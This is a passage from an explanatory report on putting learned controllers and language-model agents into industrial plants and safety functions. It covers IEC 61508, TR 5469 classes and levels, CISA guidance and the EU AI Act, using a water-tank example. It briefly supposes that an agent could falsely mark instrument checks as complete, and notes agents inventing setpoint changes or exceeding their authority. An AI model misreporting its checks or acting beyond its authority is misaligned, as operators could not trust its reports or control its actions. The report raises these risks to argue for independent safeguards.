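The case for agents is strongest in situations where conventional automation does the least. Alhazmi argues that control loops and optimisers are designed for a known operating range, and that people have to handle conditions outside it. Shutting down isn't always a good response, because accidents are concentrated in start-ups and shutdowns. During the fatal start-up at Texas City, operators had to combine a written procedure with conflicting instrument readings. Such information is closer to what a language model can process than to what a small control network takes as input.

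An agent might have noticed the conflict, but a few lines of ordinary code might have too. Alhazmi's results also leave it unclear whether a language model is needed, because a fixed table of rules kept the simulated plant within its limits just as reliably. Conventional advanced control did too, though experts had to design it for that plant.

The agent's clearer advantage was in diagnosis. Sonnet 5 identified the true cause at some point in all 15 runs that basic control would have lost, while the rule table did so in two. But the rule table reacts to alarm levels and was not built for diagnosis. Vyas and Mercangöz made a fairer comparison, using a diagnostic program that contains no language model. It ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, against 15 for GPT-5 nano and 18 for GPT-5 mini. All three had a true fault among their top three every time.

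Diagnosis also depends on what the agent knows about the plant. When Joo and Kim replayed real incidents and display readings to four models, a written description of the plant raised the share of answers that avoided the most tempting mistake from 61% to 80%. A 9-billion-parameter model with the description scored higher than a model of about 750 billion parameters without it. Lessons left in the operating journal helped little, because the agents called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials.

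Diagnosis is a better first use for language-model agents than operating valves, because a wrong diagnosis does little damage if it only gives an engineer another possibility to check. Official guidance also advises against using language models for safety decisions. *ADMITBench* adds that even a correct diagnosis can lead to an action that breaks a procedure or exceeds the agent's authority.

None of the three experiments included a start-up, so the argument for using agents during start-ups still lacks direct evidence. An agent could explain each step and spot readings that don't fit, while the PLC allows the next step only if instrument readings permit it. But an agent could mark unfinished instrument checks as complete as easily as the supervisor did at Texas City. A PLC that kept the feed valve shut until a test signal had moved the level reading and sounded the alarm would not have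 depended on a supervisor or an agent to report the checks accurately.

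## What do standards and laws require?

Standards committees wrote the current rules on safety functions with conventional hardware and software in mind, and most of the newer documents on AI are guidance that operators don't have to follow. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) found only guidelines and an unfinished draft on building AI into safety-critical systems, not a finished standard. The evidence a utility must provide depends largely on whether its learned controller runs equipment in normal operation or triggers a safety shutdown.

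### The standards in force

According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), IEC 61508 requires engineers to use specific methods to avoid systematic errors in a safety function, and to show by calculation that random faults stay below a maximum probability. A network's wrong answers are systematic errors, so the calculation does not cover them. The methods are meant for ordinary programs, which engineers specify, design, code and test module by module. The tank's one-line trip can go through those steps, but a network has no modules with separate purposes to test.

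The 2010 edition contains very little about AI. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) finds the main passage in a table of software techniques in Part 3. The relevant row covers AI that corrects faults while a system is running. It gives no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks the technique "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Designers may still use a technique marked this way if they justify it and their assessor agrees. The row doesn't cover a neural network that decides when to trip. *AI at work* (2021) concludes that the standard does not consider the specifics of AI systems, let alone learning ones.

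IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, doesn't fill the gap. The set IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment, and Fink and colleagues found nothing in the standard on neural networks in safety functions. The standard covers trip programs written in restricted languages, such as those of a PLC, and refers designers who use general-purpose languages to IEC 61508. A designer who wanted a network in the tank's trip would therefore have to use the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

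### Technology classes and usage levels

Technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) offers a way to sort cases by how far engineers can assess the technology and what role it plays in the plant. The report is a guide and contains no binding requirements.

The answer to the first question is a technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are enough only when combined with extra methods that engineers can identify. Class III covers AI for which no known methods are sufficient.

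The class depends on what someone can check, so a controller trained on data is not automatically class II or III. One of the tank's controllers opens the inlet 40% at the target level and changes the opening by 8 percentage points for every 10 cm of error. If a learning algorithm had produced those two numbers, an engineer could check them against the physics of the tank and treat the result as class I. The network with 4,481 weights needs more evidence, but it has few inputs, so bound propagation or a test of every input can supply that evidence, and class II is a reasonable claim. A large network that estimates the water level from camera images would probably be class III, because nobody can specify which images show a nearly full tank.

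One component can also contain parts of different classes. In ISO/IEC's example, a neural network runs on ordinary C++ libraries, which can be class I while the trained model is class II or III.

For class II, engineers choose the properties they need at each of three stages (collecting data, training, and running the model), then pick methods and acceptance criteria for each property. For the tank, they might require training data that include quiet nights with an outflow of 0.1 m³/s, a proof that the trained network closes the inlet when the level is above 4.25 m, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs during operation. The scheme does not define how much of this is enough, so engineers have to argue that meeting their criteria makes the risk tolerable.

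The second question determines the usage level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network decides when to close the inlet in an emergency |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for signs that the trip's valve is sticking |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the trip program |
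| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes the program that records proof tests |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network controls the inlet in normal operation |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network forecasts next month's water sales |

Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and Class III technology has no accepted route at those levels. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. The model may keep learning in service at level D, but at all other levels learning must stop before the system goes into operation.

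### Where the tank's controller belongs

The tank's network is at level C when used for ordinary control. ISO/IEC give AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as an example of that level, and the tank's network does this whenever it lets the water reach 4.5 m. If the same network were used to determine when to trip, it would be at level A1. Class II evidence could in principle support either use, but there is little reason to collect it for the trip because one line of class I logic is already enough.

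Read strictly, the scheme offers no accepted way to use a large network that nobody can analyse for ordinary control wherever its mistakes can set off a trip, even if the trip is excellent. The practical solution is to reach level D, which requires segregation and "behaviour control". Suppose the network only chooses target levels, separate PLC code rejects any target outside 2.0 to 4.2 m, and engineers have proved the conventional loop safe for every permitted sequence of targets. The network then has no obvious way to cause a demand on the trip, so its class matters much less. The utility instead has to prove that the PLC code and the loop are safe, which it knows how to do.

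The border between C and D is easy to misjudge, as a design by Flehmig and colleagues shows. Their system assists operators who pump compressed hydrogen into a ship's tank. If hydrogen leaks into a closed compartment, a group of neural networks estimates the leak rate and a statistical model forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, which automatically triggers a conventional emergency shutdown. An input guard checks the sensor data, a monitor checks the models, and a human supervisor can override them.

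Flehmig and colleagues put the AI at level D because the shutdown works independently of it. That reading is defensible, since nothing in the AI can stop the shutdown from acting. But the forecast is meant to let operators avoid the shutdown. If it succeeds, it lowers the demand rate, which is the report's own example of level C. An over-optimistic forecast could also raise the rate by leading operators to wait. At level C, the models would need class II evidence. The researchers trained and tested them on releases in an open-ended channel because they found no open data from a ship's compartment, and those results would be weak support for a class II claim.

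The scheme also leaves out inherently safe design. IEC 61508 puts such design first, protective devices second and information for users last, but TR 5469 deals only with AI in protective devices. An overflow pipe on the tank, which is an inherently safe design measure, would reduce the harm from a bad network more reliably than any choice of class or level.

### The next edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring the technology classes into the main standard. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I software, and class II software when the standard is used with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation. Class III software appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it.

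That note could mislead buyers. A supplier might truthfully offer a SIL 2 computer for running a class III network. The SIL would describe how rarely the computer breaks down, but a computer that works perfectly can still run a network that opens the inlet at 4.9 m. There is still no route for class III software itself, as in TR 5469.

The new edition also adds few requirements of its own. IEC (2026) describes the passage on AI as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. The draft of the software part, IEC (2025), still follows the sequence of specification, design, coding, testing and modification. Designers of class II systems will have to consult TS 22440 for most material specific to learning.

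| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | The current edition, published in 2010 |
| IEC 61508, third edition, Parts 1 and 2 | Voting due to close on 13 November 2026 |
| IEC 61508, third edition, Part 3 (software) | Registered for formal approval on 1 June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Part 3 (examples) | Voting on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 |

The dates for IEC 61508 fit the 61508 Association's expectation that the edition will appear in early 2027. TS 22440 seems to be further behind. ISO/IEC list its third part as a committee draft, a stage at which national experts are still proposing changes, and Flehmig and colleagues describe the whole specification as a committee draft. If IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, its route for class II will depend on a document that nobody can yet apply.

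Once published, TS 22440 should be more useful than its predecessor, TR 5469, because ISO/IEC plan for its first part to set requirements, while TR 5469 only provides information. The planned scope includes AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI that helps design or verify a safety function. The last category would include a language model that writes the trip's program or its tests.

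### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight partner agencies deals with ordinary control more directly than the safety standards do. It advises operators to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before turning to AI. A PID loop already holds the tank's level well, so the utility would have to explain what a network adds, such as cheaper pumping, and whether that is worth the extra complexity.

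If the utility goes ahead, CISA advises it to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay. The tank changes too fast for a person to approve each valve movement. The utility can let a person approve the network's target levels while a conventional control loop moves the valve, or give the network direct control within narrow limits. The guidance does not specify how narrow those limits should be.

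The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance what drop in performance triggers the switch. The type of fallback also matters. Suppose the computer that runs the tank's network crashes when the water level is 3.0 m, with the inlet fully open and the outflow at its minimum. If the PLC holds the last command, the water reaches the trip in 37.5 s. If the PLC hands the valve to a PID loop with a target of 3.5 m, the loop can close it in time.

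According to the guidance, adding an AI system "inevitably generates new failure states" for the plant, and operators should include these in their safety and incident procedures. For the tank, these might include the network no longer updating its command, the network receiving a level in the wrong units, an update changing the network overnight, and a handover leaving two controllers moving the same valve. The procedures should also explain how staff can bypass or replace the AI, because a technician would have less than a minute to work that out during an incident.

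CISA's firmest position is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants. Its reason is that the models can make up plausible but false information. Joo and Kim's agents did this when they described setpoint changes that had never happened.

Some of the advice is for purchase contracts, which should require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and to warn customers if they discover that the product can give improper advice or take a wrong action. Contracts should also let operators switch those features off. These terms help protect a utility whose supplier builds a neural network into an ordinary pump controller, since the utility might otherwise never learn of it.

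Following the document is voluntary, and it does not override existing law. It also acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly address office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### European law

The EU AI Act is binding and sets its strictest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, its high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The tank is part of a water supply, so the Act could apply. Refineries and chemical works are not on the list, though product laws can apply to the equipment they buy.

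Whether the Act covers the tank's network depends on the term "safety component". In the 2024 text, this means a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A network inside the trip clearly qualifies. The ordinary controller seems to qualify too, since a wrong command can start an overflow. But one of the Act's explanatory recitals describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. The tank can't work without something to control its inlet, so the ordinary controller doesn't fit that description. A recital helps interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a utility would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

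The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, who develop a system or put their name to it, and deployers, who use it. A utility that trains and uses its own controller is both. Providers must have a risk management process, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, provision for human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. For the infrastructure uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs.

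None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved their start dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Following IEC 61508 does not automatically satisfy European law. A product that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that the European version of IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU product directive. A manufacturer can still cite IEC 61508 in support of a declaration of conformity, but has to show how following it meets the legal requirements.

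The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive in January 2027. It applies to assemblies with powered moving parts, such as a packaged pump or compressor, so it would cover some of the equipment around the tank but not the tank itself. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning in service clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether a network with fixed weights does. The requirement doesn't apply to a learned controller that only runs a pump efficiently and performs no safety function.

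### Nuclear and electricity regulators

Nuclear regulators have so far issued principles for AI rather than new rules. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Under its principles, an application needs more care if a failure would have worse consequences or if the AI has more autonomy. A tool that suggests when to service a pump would need much less evidence than one that controls reactor cooling. The principles are not binding, and an operator still has to justify any change to a reactor under the ordinary licensing rules.

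Electricity rules usually apply to a learned controller because of its effect on the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, covers a device in its cybersecurity standards if the loss or misuse of the device would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A learned controller that can disconnect a large power station meets that test, just as a conventional controller would. But these standards deal with matters such as access, software changes and recovery, so a learned controller could satisfy them all and still give bad commands.

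Grid connection rules specify what a power plant must do at the point where it joins the grid, whatever controller it uses. Spain, for example, required some generators to stay connected up to 435 kV. Such a rule needs no definition of AI, and an inspector can test a learned controller against it. But the Iberian blackout showed that these rules have limits, because renewable plants made the voltage swings worse by complying with one.

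### Process, function or outcome

Standards and laws differ in what they count as evidence. Some require evidence of a sound process, meaning that competent people took the right steps and recorded them. Others require evidence that a function works reliably when needed. A requirement about the outcome would concern the physical result, such as whether water stays in a tank.

| Instrument | Binding? | Network in ordinary control | Network inside the trip | Evidence |
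|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | If a law, regulator or contract requires it | Counted as a cause of demands | Covered, but with no method for networks | Sound process and reliable function |
| TR 5469 | No | Level C, or D if it can't affect the trip | Level A1 | Sound process, with criteria chosen case by case |
| CISA guidance | No | Limited authority and a fallback | Advice against language models | Sound process and a working fallback |
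| EU AI Act | From December 2027 for infrastructure | Unclear | Covered in the listed services | Sound process |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From January 2027 | No special assessment | Outside assessment if the equipment is machinery and the network "self-evolving" | Reliable function and safe machine |
| Grid connection rules | Yes | Covered through the plant's behaviour | Covered through the plant's behaviour | Outcome at the connection point |

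This choice matters if, for example, somebody leaves open a bypass pipe around the tank's inlet. Water can then enter through the pipe even if the network's developers have complete records and the trip closes its valve on every demand. A document about the process or the function would reveal the problem only if the hazard study had covered other ways for water to enter.

IEC 61508 requires a hazard study. Its aim is a tolerable risk for the whole plant, and the team has to identify hazardous events before it specifies any safety function. The team therefore considers outcomes at the start, but most of the later evidence concerns the safety function. If a contractor adds a bypass five years later, the certificate for the safety trip stays the same. The standard relies on the operator to review the change and reopen the hazard study.

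The AI Act has a different weakness, which is that its requirements for human oversight, logs and documentation don't limit how often the tank may overflow. These measures help investigators after an accident, and they may prevent some accidents by making developers think more carefully. An engineer who has to meet both the Act and IEC 61508 would still get the numerical target from IEC 61508.

### Too strict, or too loose?

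The scheme accepts class III technology only where it can't affect a safety function, which means it can't improve one either. Critics can argue that this is too strict, since ISO/IEC value AI in safety functions for its potential to reduce risk in new ways. A network can use information that a fixed threshold can't. Flehmig and colleagues mention images, which conventional safety logic may not process reliably.

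The tank's valve shows the kind of improvement this could rule out. With yearly tests, hidden valve failures account for 80% of the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose a network could recognise half of those failures from the valve actuator's current, in time for a repair. The valve's PFD would halve to 0.00438 and the trip's would fall from 0.0110 to 0.0066, moving the trip from SIL 1 to SIL 2. As a diagnostic inside the safety system, the network would be at level A2. If the network is class III, the utility can't claim this improvement.

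The case for refusing the claim is that nobody has shown that the network catches half of failures. If it catches only one in ten, the trip's PFD is 0.0101, and the trip is still SIL 1. A utility that believed the higher figure might also cut back on proof tests. The utility can get most of the benefit by running the network outside the safety system to prompt maintenance and leaving it out of the PFD calculation. Under the strict rule, it then forgoes a lower calculated PFD and may need a second valve test each year, but technicians still find the sticking valve sooner. The objection to the strict rule is stronger where no conventional sensor exists and a network would be the only protection.

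Others worry about ordinary control, which is outside the safety function and where the safety standards require least. The cooling plants and distillation columns that already use learned controllers all use them for ordinary control. Designers conventionally assume that a control system fails dangerously once in ten years. If the network controlling the tank really causes one demand on the trip each year, they will underestimate the frequency of overflows tenfold, and the trip's paperwork will not show the error. TR 5469 recognises this problem at level C but is not binding, the CISA guidance is voluntary, and the AI Act may not apply.

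Two limits in the draft of IEC 61508 add to this concern. BSI excludes a single system that can make the risk tolerable on its own and needs less reliability than SIL 1. A learned controller could therefore be the only protection on a smaller tank, where an overflow would do modest damage, without having to meet the standard. The standard also mainly covers harm to people and the environment. Engineers may apply it to economic losses, but it might not cover a town losing its water for a day unless someone is likely to be hurt.

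The weak point is the assumed demand rate, which operators can check. A regulator could require the utility to declare the rate it assumes for its learned controller and to report every trip and every blocked command. If the declared rate is one demand in ten years and is accurate, the chance of two or more demands in a single year is about 0.5%. Two trips in the first year would therefore be good grounds for removing the network from control duty until someone finds the cause, and the regulator would not need to know how the network works. Extending the full safety standard to every controller would be a poor remedy, because operators would lose the freedom to change control software often.
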